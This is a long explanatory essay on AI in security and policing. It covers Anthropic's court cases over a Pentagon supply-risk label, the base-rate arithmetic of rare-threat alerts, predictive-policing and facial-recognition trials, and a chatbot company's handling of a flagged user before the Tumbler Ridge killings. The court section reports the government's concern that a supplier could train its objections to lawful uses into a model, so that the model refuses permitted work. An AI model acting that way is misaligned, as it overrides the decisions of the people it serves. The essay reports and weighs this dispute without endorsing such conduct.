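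Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal court of appeals, three judges |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
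| Does it require a hostile supplier? | Yes, an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | No, as the majority read it |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion of Claude lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government didn't dispute this, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

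In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while the case went ahead. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September he and Judge Neomi Rao held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

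Unpredictability alone is a weak reason to single out one company, since every large model is unpredictable. The government's better argument is that a supplier that objects to some lawful uses might train those objections into its next model, where they would be hard to find. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the California record contains no explanation of why those tests wouldn't be enough.

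On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The request was still pending in late November, so the September ruling remained in place, but it didn't overturn the California decision, which concerns the other law.

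### A company or an elected government

The best argument for the government's position is democratic. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do. If each supplier adds its own limits, commanders have to follow a second set of rules that no legislature passed, and the supplier may have its own view of what counts as "mass surveillance". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product. Concern about whoever commands the system also supports the government's position, because two of the three routes to a coup can start inside an AI company.

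Anthropic's best argument is that restricting AI to "lawful" uses is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Cost used to limit surveillance, but AI removes that limit before legislators have replaced it. The executive branch, which wants to use the tool, usually decides first what is lawful. A developer may also understand its model's failures better than a general does. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the government can cut off a company's other business because it declined two uses, few suppliers will risk refusing anything.

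The two sides are closer on principle than the insults suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepts that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. They disagree about whether the government may also treat the refusal as a security threat. I would separate that from the question of who should set the limits, because winning in court would protect Anthropic from punishment but wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using AI for either purpose.

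A company's refusal changes what the military does only if no other supplier is willing to step in. On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, with a "safety layer" that Amodei described to his staff as "safety theater". If one company were so far ahead that nobody could replace it, its refusal would matter a great deal, but it would then hold the kind of veto Hegseth objected to. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that applied to every supplier and every defence secretary. Such a law would also give a law-following agent a much clearer standard than "all lawful uses".

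## How often an alarm is right when the crime is rare

Each side in these disputes makes an assumption about how often an alert is right, which depends on how accurate the software is and how rare the threat is. For the rarest crimes, even very accurate software can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, and suppose a system examines N people. Of these, p·N are real threats, and the system flags s·p·N of them. The other (1 − p)·N people are harmless, and it flags f·(1 − p)·N of them. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N cancels out, which leaves:

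precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose 500 people in a country of 50 million are plotting attacks, so p is 1 in 100,000. A system with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 495 of the plotters. It also flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 50,000 people. Its precision is therefore about 1%.

Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because it would add only five correct alerts. For an alert to be as likely right as wrong, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. In general, if a system catches nearly every threat, half of its alerts are right only when its false positive rate is about as low as the base rate.

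Critics have published much worse ratios. *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) reviewed the research and concluded that such algorithms don't work for detecting terrorism. Its ratio would follow if, for example, one person in ten million were a terrorist and the false positive rate were 1%. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, Schneier imagined a system that sifts a trillion emails, phone calls and purchases a year for ten plots. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would raise a billion false alarms for every real plot. But he counts each event separately, and an agency would probably combine what it knew about a person before raising an alert. All these ratios are calculated from assumed inputs, so they illustrate how rarity affects precision but don't measure any real system.

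### A second check

An agency can check an alert before acting on it. Suppose a second check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's. It would confirm 470 of the 495 flagged plotters and clear all but about 500 of the harmless people. Precision would rise to about 48%, but the agency would miss another 25 plotters.

| | First system alone | With an independent second check | With a second check that repeats many of the same mistakes |
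| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plotters flagged | 495 | 470 | 470 |
| Harmless people flagged | About 50,000 | About 500 | About 10,000 |
| Precision | About 1% | About 48% | About 4% |

The last column is closer to what usually happens. A false positive rate of 1% may be realistic for harmless people in general, but the second check is applied only to the 50,000 people who most resemble plotters. A novelist researching a bombing may read the same web pages as a bomber, and a second check based on those pages will probably flag the novelist again. The table assumes that the second check wrongly confirms 20% of such people as suspects. A check is closer to independent if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether the person has contacted a known suspect. An analyst who has already seen the machine's result isn't fully independent either.

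### The cameras in Western Australia

Precision can be far higher when software looks for particular faces. Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition at 43 places between 22 June and 31 October 2026. According to WA Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. The force reports 122 arrests, encounters with 146 registered sex offenders, and ten people identified for welfare checks.

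The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, which is the nine wrong alerts divided by all the faces scanned. British police guidance, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), defines the false alert rate the same way. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) instead divides the nine by the 292 alerts and gets 3.08%, so precision was about 97%. Both figures are correct, but they use different denominators, as do the two percentages from Wood Green.

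Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wanted to measure errors by court outcomes instead. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) quotes him as saying that if courts don't convict half of those arrested, "the 'incorrect' rate will be 50%". That rate would measure the prosecution's success more than the software's accuracy, because the software can correctly identify a wanted man whom a jury later acquits. His other objection, that police scanned all these people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever", doesn't depend on an error rate.

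The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest but that officers questioned the person each time. Officers are supposed to assess an alert before approaching anyone, but that assessment did not prevent any of these nine mistaken approaches.

These results are much better than the false alert rate of 0.1% or less that Britain's College of Policing suggests for most situations. At 0.1%, the Australian system would have raised about 1,380 false alerts alongside its 283 correct ones, so only 17% of its alerts would have been right. Electronic Frontiers Australia warned that a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 false alarms for every 100,000 people, IT Brief Australia reported. The trial had fewer than one per 100,000. Essex Police in England did about as well, with one wrong alert out of 61 after 383,356 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Essex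 Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

The Australian force hasn't published the trial's sensitivity. The College of Policing says a force can measure sensitivity only by adding known people, such as its own staff, to a watchlist and sending them past the cameras. The system compared faces with images of 8,000 people who had an outstanding arrest warrant or a child sex conviction, according to AAP's *AI assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people*. The state has about three million residents, so if the 8,000 had passed the cameras as often as everyone else, they would have accounted for about 3,700 of the scans. The system raised only 283 correct alerts. Perhaps many of the 8,000 live elsewhere, avoid marked police vans or weren't on the list every day, but the software may also have missed some.

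### Why faces are easier than intentions

The system in Western Australia correctly flagged about one face in 4,900, so the people it was meant to find were at least 20 times as common as the plotters in the example. Its false positive rate was also about 150 times lower than the example's. Most of its advantage therefore came from this lower rate, which will be hard to reproduce in software that predicts people's intentions.

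Developers can test face matching on huge numbers of pictures of known people, but they often can't tell whether a prediction that someone will carry out an attack was right. If the person never attacks, the alert may have been wrong, or the person may have changed their mind or noticed the police. Plotters can also try to avoid being flagged by behaving like everyone else, whereas wanted people can't easily change their faces.

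A correct match also establishes much less than a correct prediction, because it shows only that the person is on the list, not that he or she is about to commit a crime.

### Too few attacks to learn from

Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that software can't learn to recognise terrorists because there have been too few of them. Retailers can study millions of customers, and banks have thousands of known card frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and the attackers planned each one differently. An agency could instead treat any unusual behaviour as suspicious, but most people who behave unusually are harmless, and terrorists could avoid detection by acting normally.

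After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched American records for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest links to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers, a precision of about 0.4%, and he already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated. The list did narrow the search greatly, since 1,200 names drawn at random would almost certainly have included no hijackers. But this doesn't show whether the same criteria would have found the next group of attackers.

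Skynet, the leaked American programme that McKendrick judged ineffective, had the same shortage of examples. The US National Security Agency tested it with data on seven known terrorists and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*. The software learned from six of the terrorists and then had to find the seventh among the ordinary users. Even if the test is repeated with each of the seven held out in turn, one more hit or miss changes the measured sensitivity by 14 percentage points.

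False positives are much easier to measure, because harmless people are plentiful. If a system examined 300,000 of them without raising an alert, its developers could be about 95% confident that its false positive rate was below 1 in 100,000. Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping* proposes a similar test for software that scans conversations. The agency would first find a threshold with an acceptable false positive rate, then count how many known criminal messages the software flagged at that threshold. The article also recommends that governments report their false positive rates. Agencies could do this even with few known terrorists to test on. However, Harper (2007) told US senators that secrecy made it hard to know even which programmes used data mining.

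Models that forecast where attacks will happen have more data to learn from, because attacks are common in some parts of the world. According to Zhejiang University, one model from a team led by Andre Python combines 20 lasting features of a place, such as income per head, with 14 that reflect the effect of earlier attacks. A forecast like this could help a government decide where to send guards, but it doesn't identify a suspect.

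Jonas and Harper prefer to start with people already under suspicion. Two of the September 11 hijackers were on a US watchlist by late August 2001, and one had been listed in the San Diego phone book under his own name. The FBI assigned the search for the other to a single agent, treated it as routine and gave him 30 days to open a case. Several of the hijackers also shared addresses, phone numbers or credit cards, so finding one could have led to others.

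Checking a known suspect's associates works better partly because it raises the base rate. If one in 50 associates were involved in a plot, the system whose alarms were right 1% of the time for the whole population would be right about 95% of the time for this group. That estimate is optimistic, because a plotter's innocent friends probably look more suspicious than strangers do. The method also cannot find an attacker who has no contact with known suspects.

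A committee of the US National Research Council similarly concluded that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" (quoted in SmartData Collective). According to the magazine Reason (2009), the committee objected to scanning the general population for suspicious patterns, but not to searching data about particular suspects.

### From passenger lists to confirmed cases

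Airline screening is one of the few areas where authorities have compared automated alerts with later checks. EU countries compare passengers' booking details with police databases and with criteria for suspicious travel. In a 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people the system flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when staff reviewed them. Much of the task is matching names, but precision was still no more than about 17% because airlines don't verify all the details passengers give. A confirmed match isn't necessarily a terrorist, since the system also looks for people involved in other serious crimes.

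American airports used a behavioural profile of hijackers around 1970. Only 6% of the people officers searched because of it were armed, according to a court case cited in Taipale's *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Both systems did better than the 1% in the example, but they were used to find something more common than terrorism. A passenger with a gun in 1970 wasn't necessarily planning a hijacking.

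### When a ranked list helps

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, replied to Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate. He accepted the arithmetic and gave his own example, in which there were about 100 false alerts for every terrorist found. But he objected that real systems don't treat one alert from one database as conclusive. They rank people, examine those near the top more closely, and collect more data only on those who remain suspicious. When investigators confirm a plotter, they can trace that person's contacts to find others whom an earlier stage missed.

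Taipale also answered the complaint that there are too few attacks for software to learn from. Software can learn to detect more common activities that often come before an attack, such as identity theft, buying weapons or attending a training camp, and an agency can look for people who show several of them. This provides more examples, but most people who steal an identity aren't planning an attack, and there are still few cases from which to learn which of them are. The evidence Taipale cited for screening in stages came from model systems, and he said that real systems needed more research.

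His strongest point is about lift, the data-mining term for how much more common real cases are on the list than in the population. In the example, only 1% of the people flagged are plotters, but that is nearly 1,000 times the base rate. If an analyst could reliably clear or confirm each name in an hour, about 30 analysts could check the whole list in a year and find nearly all the plotters. Most governments would consider that well worth the money. But if each name required a police raid or constant surveillance, checking the list would be unaffordable and would greatly harm about 50,000 innocent people.

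A low-precision list is therefore useful if the first look takes few resources, does little harm to the person concerned and can distinguish a plotter from an innocent person. It is more useful still if investigators already have more leads than they can follow, because the ranking then puts existing leads in order and doesn't create suspicion of people whom nobody had reason to investigate. Jonas himself had written, in a blog post that Taipale quotes, that data mining can be "quite useful" for setting such priorities, for instance among hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas. Investigators should still test the ranking against the order they would otherwise have used.

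A ranked list still needs a threshold, because someone has to decide how far down to go. If that cutoff depends on how many officers are free, police could visit a person in a quiet week but not in a busy one.

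## What police trials of prediction and face recognition found

Several police forces have tested whether a computer's ranking is better than the one they would otherwise have used. In the early tests, the software mostly ranked places by their risk of crime. This is easier than finding terrorists, because burglaries and car thefts are common and tend to recur in the same streets. But police can already map past crimes and patrol the worst spots, which is known to reduce crime, so the software has to improve on an effective method.

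### Forecasting where crime will happen

The best result for the software comes from Los Angeles. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Their model assumes that some places always have more crime than others, and that each new crime temporarily raises the risk nearby. In three divisions of the city's police, patrols received a map drawn by the model on randomly chosen days and one drawn by a crime analyst on the others. Both maps marked the same number of small boxes, about 150 metres across.

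The model's boxes contained about 4.7% of the crimes that followed, and the analysts' boxes about 2.1%. The model's lead was smaller in a second trial in Kent, England, which compared only the forecasts. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, reports that the Los Angeles patrols using the model had 7.4% less burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles per 1,000 minutes of patrol than those using the analysts' maps. That figure depends on how long officers spent in the boxes, so it doesn't mean crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4%.

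George Mohler and his co-author Jeffrey Brantingham had founded PredPol, a company that sold this method to police forces. Another co-author was a Los Angeles police officer. Random assignment prevents researchers from giving the software the easy days, but they still choose what to measure and how to analyse it. Because the result was so valuable to its authors, independent researchers need to repeat the trial.

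Independent researchers got a less encouraging result in Shreveport, Louisiana. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared districts that received forecasts with districts that used conventional maps of past crime. According to *Micro Places*, a summary from CEBCP, a university centre for crime policy, the police updated the forecasts monthly and based them partly on past property crime and juvenile arrests. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) says that every district in the programme used the forecasts as planned, but there was no statistical evidence that crime fell.

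Officers used the forecasts very differently from district to district, and the trial had only a few districts to compare. The failure could therefore be due to the forecasts, the patrols or the size of the experiment. The National Institute of Justice recommends that later trials use the same tactics and effort in both groups and check whether the two kinds of map mark different places. If a forecast marks nearly the same streets as an ordinary crime map, even a perfect trial will show little difference.

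In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and his colleagues tested three ways of responding to crime forecasts. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups, three of which used forecasts from a program called HunchLab. In the first group, officers simply heard about the predicted areas at roll call. The second group assigned a marked police car to those areas, and the third assigned an unmarked car with officers in plain clothes. The fourth group policed as usual, without the software. The experiment covered property crime for three months and violent crime for another three.

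Only the marked cars seemed to help. Property crime in their areas was 31% lower than expected, and 40% lower in the eight hours after a patrol. Yet CrimeSolutions rates the programme "No Effects". Both descriptions are defensible because the predicted areas were so small that they had very few crimes to prevent. If an area had 11 crimes instead of an expected 16, for example, that would be a 31% fall, but a difference of five could easily be chance.

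Even if the reduction was real, it may have had little to do with the software. The officers in the marked cars didn't have to answer ordinary emergency calls, and no comparison group sent a similar car to places chosen by an analyst. The result suggests that a visible police car deters thieves, which police already knew. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, describes how researchers also rode along in the cars to see where the forecasts fitted or clashed with the officers' own judgement. These clashes matter because a forecast can't prevent crime if officers trust their own judgement over it and drive elsewhere.

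In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers largely ignored the forecasts. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of the news site The Markup obtained 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software had made for the town in 2018, all for places that police did not patrol at the time. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate for burglary predictions was about 0.1%.

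Even a useful forecast can have a low success rate, because most small boxes have no crime on most days. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 670 of the software's boxes. If it had one burglary a day, a box chosen at random would contain a burglary in about 0.07% of half-day shifts. On that assumption, the burglary forecasts were only slightly better than chance. The count doesn't measure deterrence, but it gives a police chief little reason to send a car.

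Some of the apparent disagreement among these studies arises because they measured different things. The Los Angeles trial compared a model with an analyst, the Philadelphia trial compared forecast-based patrols with ordinary policing, and The Markup counted correct predictions that nobody had acted on. Together they suggest that software can sometimes choose places better than an analyst, but they provide only weak evidence that this reduces crime more than patrolling the usual hot spots.

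Most of the products have since disappeared. Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018, and Los Angeles police dropped it in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, better known for its gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers. It had already bought HunchLab, and it now sells its own patrol-planning software. The British government announced in 2025 that it would fund an AI crime map, which it hopes will work across England and Wales by 2030. Newer models may well forecast better, but the old trials are not evidence of that.

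### The Chicago list

In 2013 Chicago's police began using a list of people they thought most likely to be involved in a shooting, as victims or offenders. The first version contained 426 names and relied heavily on whether someone had been arrested alongside people who were later murdered. In a 2016 evaluation, Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND compared the people on the list with others who had similar records, and examined whether the city's murder trend had changed.

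The murder trend didn't change, and the people on the list were about as likely to be shot or killed as the comparison group. However, they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on how to help them, and the researchers suspected that detectives had used the list to find suspects.

During the first year, three of the city's 405 murder victims were on the list. The list therefore included about 0.7% of murder victims (its sensitivity), and about 0.7% of the people on it were murdered (its precision). People on the list were nearly 50 times as likely to be murdered as the average Chicagoan, but if police had protected all of them perfectly, they would have prevented fewer than one murder in 100.

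The Chicago Police Department replied that RAND had studied an early version of the programme. Later versions scored almost 400,000 people. In January 2020 the city's inspector general reported that the department had stopped using the programme in November 2019. The inspector general criticised its unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

Models can identify people at high risk of being shot, despite the list's failure. In 2022 Sara Heller and colleagues trained a model on police records of nearly 644,000 people in Chicago and tested it on a later period. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the average rate. The researchers predicted who would be shot rather than who would be arrested because arrests partly reflect where police choose to look, while gunshot wounds are much harder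 to overlook. They proposed using the scores to offer help. A social worker can offer all 500 people a job or therapy even if 435 of them would not be shot within 18 months, but nobody could justify arresting them.

### Predicting murderers in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Justice worked on predicting who will kill. In 2025 the campaign group Statewatch obtained documents about the ministry's "Homicide Prediction Project", later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". Greater Manchester Police had supplied records on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The data-sharing agreement covered details such as mental health, addiction and self-harm.

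Statewatch said the records included people with no criminal conviction, among them victims of domestic abuse, but the ministry said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction. The ministry described the project as research into whether more data would improve the risk assessments that prison and probation staff already make. It promised a report. In 2025 it had no operational tool.

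Murder is so rare that such a tool would have trouble predicting it even with good data. Suppose 50 people in a file of 500,000 will kill someone, and software flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag 40 future killers and about 25,000 people who will never kill anybody. A probation officer might still find the score useful for deciding whom to see more often. But if officials used it to delay releases from prison, they would almost always be punishing someone who was not going to kill.

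### How patrols can confirm a forecast

A forecast can also change the records that produce the next one. The feedback works as follows.

1. Software sends more officers to the district with the most recorded crime.
2. The officers notice offences there that nobody would have recorded otherwise, such as drug use in the street.
3. They record these offences, so the district's total rises.
4. The software treats the higher total as a sign of more crime and sends even more officers.

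Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California, in 2016. They used a national health survey to estimate where people took illegal drugs, and found that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, poorer areas. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the arrest records, it would have sent police mainly to those areas and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they also assumed that extra patrols would discover 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, the algorithm rated crime in those places as increasingly likely.

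The study was only a simulation, and PredPol said that it didn't use its software to forecast drug crime. Records of drug offences depend especially heavily on where officers patrol, because the people involved rarely call the police, whereas burglary victims usually do. In the Los Angeles field trial, police made more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there.

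*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two districts. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the district it represents and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to patrol that district again.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60% of its visits to district A and 30% of its visits to district B. A therefore has two-thirds of the crime, so patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 67% of their time there. The table starts with 50 balls for each district and assumes average outcomes throughout.

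| Patrols so far | Share going to A, uncorrected | Share going to A, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 67% |

Without a correction, A eventually receives almost every patrol, although B has a third of the crime. If the districts had equal crime but A began with twice as many balls, A would on average keep receiving twice as many patrols, and the error in the initial records would never be corrected.

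The correction gives less weight to crimes found in places where police were already likely to go. After finding a crime, the police draw a second ball and add a new one only if the second ball has the other colour. If a is the share of patrols going to A, the chance of adding a ball for A on any day is a × 0.6 × (1 − a), and the chance of adding one for B is (1 − a) × 0.3 × a. The first is twice the second whatever a is, so the urn settles at the right proportion.

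Crime reports from the public also weaken the feedback loop, but Ensign and Friedler show that they don't remove it. The correction changes only the input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's code. However, it assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers in A search more people, or record things that officers in B would ignore, the corrected model will treat that difference as a difference in crime.

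### Face recognition in the laboratory

The US standards institute NIST regularly tests face recognition algorithms on millions of photographs. In 2018 it reported that the best of them failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014. NEC, the Japanese company whose software London's police use, reported that its algorithm had a failure rate of 0.07% in NIST's 2025 results, on a database of 12 million people. These tests use fairly good still pictures, whereas a street camera films people as they walk past, often at an angle.

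NIST's largest study of differences between demographic groups, published in 2019, covered 189 algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to mistake two people for the same person in some groups as in others. The rates of this error were particularly high for West African, East African and East Asian faces, although several Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asian faces. Rates were usually higher for women than for men. The differences were much smaller for the most accurate algorithms, and in a few cases too small to detect, so they are not inevitable.

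Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested three face recognition systems that police use or might use. In 2023 it found that NEC's live system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist at a match threshold of 0.60. With 10,000 people on the list, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 at that threshold. At lower thresholds, it wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often than others. At 0.64, which London's police normally use, it wrongly flagged nobody in the test.

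In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's system at a threshold of 55 on that product's scale and again measured a sensitivity of 89%. Sensitivity was highest for Black men, at 94%, and lowest for white men, at 86%, but this difference could have been due to chance. It varied slightly more between locations, from 84% in Oxford Street on one day to 93% at Piccadilly Circus on another.

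The worst results were for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. At one of the lower thresholds the laboratory tested, software from the German company Cognitec returned false matches for people who weren't in the database at rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the problem, then lowered it again because officers complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were probably useful leads, but recovering them meant accepting errors that fell mostly on Asian people and Black women. The Home Office said at the time that it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias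 in testing.

In November 2026 police inspectors reported that the retrospective algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found officers searching with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, and laboratory error rates don't apply to such searches.

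### London's cameras

London's Metropolitan Police has published more results from live facial recognition than almost any other force. The figures for the year to September 2025 come from its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and from *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025). The force's log for 2026 gives no totals, so the second column shows sums of the figures for individual deployments.

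| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | More than 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | About 2,880 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Arrests | 962 | About 1,500 |

Precision is even higher than in the Western Australian trial. Officers counted about 50 of the 2026 alerts as correct without confirming them, but precision would still be about 98% if all 50 were wrong. In the first year, no false alert led to an arrest. Officers let four of the ten falsely flagged people pass and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

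More than half of the alerts that year didn't lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged weren't wanted for arrest. This is consistent with these figures, since the watchlist also includes people under court-imposed conditions. Of those arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the force and 85 had breached conditions. Some people were in more than one category.

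Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. According to the BBC, the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. The small sample isn't a convincing explanation by itself. If everyone who passed the cameras had the same chance of a false alert, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people about once in 80 times in a crowd that was 40% Black, and about once in 600 times in a crowd that was 30% Black. About 14% of London's residents are Black.

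The crowds scanned may not resemble London as a whole, because police choose where to put the cameras. Zoë Garbett, a Green politician who wants to halt the expansion, says that over half of deployments were in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the city average (London Assembly, 2026). The make-up of the watchlist also matters, since people are most easily confused with others who look like them. Either explanation would mean that the algorithm accounts for less of the disparity. Innocent Black Londoners would still face more of the mistakes, although there were only ten in a year.

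Results also depend heavily on where the cameras are. According to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026), the trial at London railway stations eventually scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. It produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests. Around Notting Hill over the carnival weekend of 2026, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 293,000 faces and made 129 arrests. Both systems made very few false matches, and the difference in arrests seems to be because many more wanted people went to the carnival.

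### Arrests and prevented crimes

An arrest doesn't necessarily prevent a crime. Officers might have found some of these people anyway, by knocking on their doors or stopping them for something else. Others may have been wanted for missing a court date and had no plans to hurt anyone. The officers beside the cameras could also have done other work, which might have prevented more crime or less.

The police's best evidence is from Croydon, in south London, where they used cameras fixed to street furniture between October 2025 and March 2026. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports that crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced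 one false alert.

This fall may have several causes. The police chose Croydon partly because it had a lot of crime, and places chosen after a bad year often improve anyway. The published comparison doesn't include a similar town centre without cameras, so it can't separate the cameras' effect from that of the extra officers or a wider fall in crime. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that London's police also partly credit the technology for the city's record-low murder rate. But murder also fell sharply in many American cities at about the same time, and very few of them use live facial recognition.

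In a 2024 study, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities using records from 1997 to 2020. They found that violent crime and murder fell further in cities whose police had adopted facial recognition, and that racial disparities in arrests for violence didn't grow. Facial recognition may not fully explain the larger falls, because cities that buy it early may also buy other technology or hire better detectives. Most of those police forces used it to identify suspects after a crime, so the study provides little evidence about cameras that scan everyone in the street.

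None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial of live face recognition cameras, so nobody yet knows how many crimes they prevent. London could run such a trial fairly easily, because its police already move the cameras between dozens of town centres. They could choose at random which centres get cameras in a given month, send the same number of officers without cameras to the rest, and compare reported crime in the two groups and in the streets nearby.

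## When a chatbot company detects a possible attacker

People tell chatbots things that street cameras can't detect. Chatbot companies use software to scan conversations for signs of violence, and their staff sometimes report a user to the police on the company's own initiative, which is called a referral. In the best-known case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decided against a referral and the user later killed eight people.

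### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's software flagged the killer's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. The company's vice-president of global policy described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who come back.

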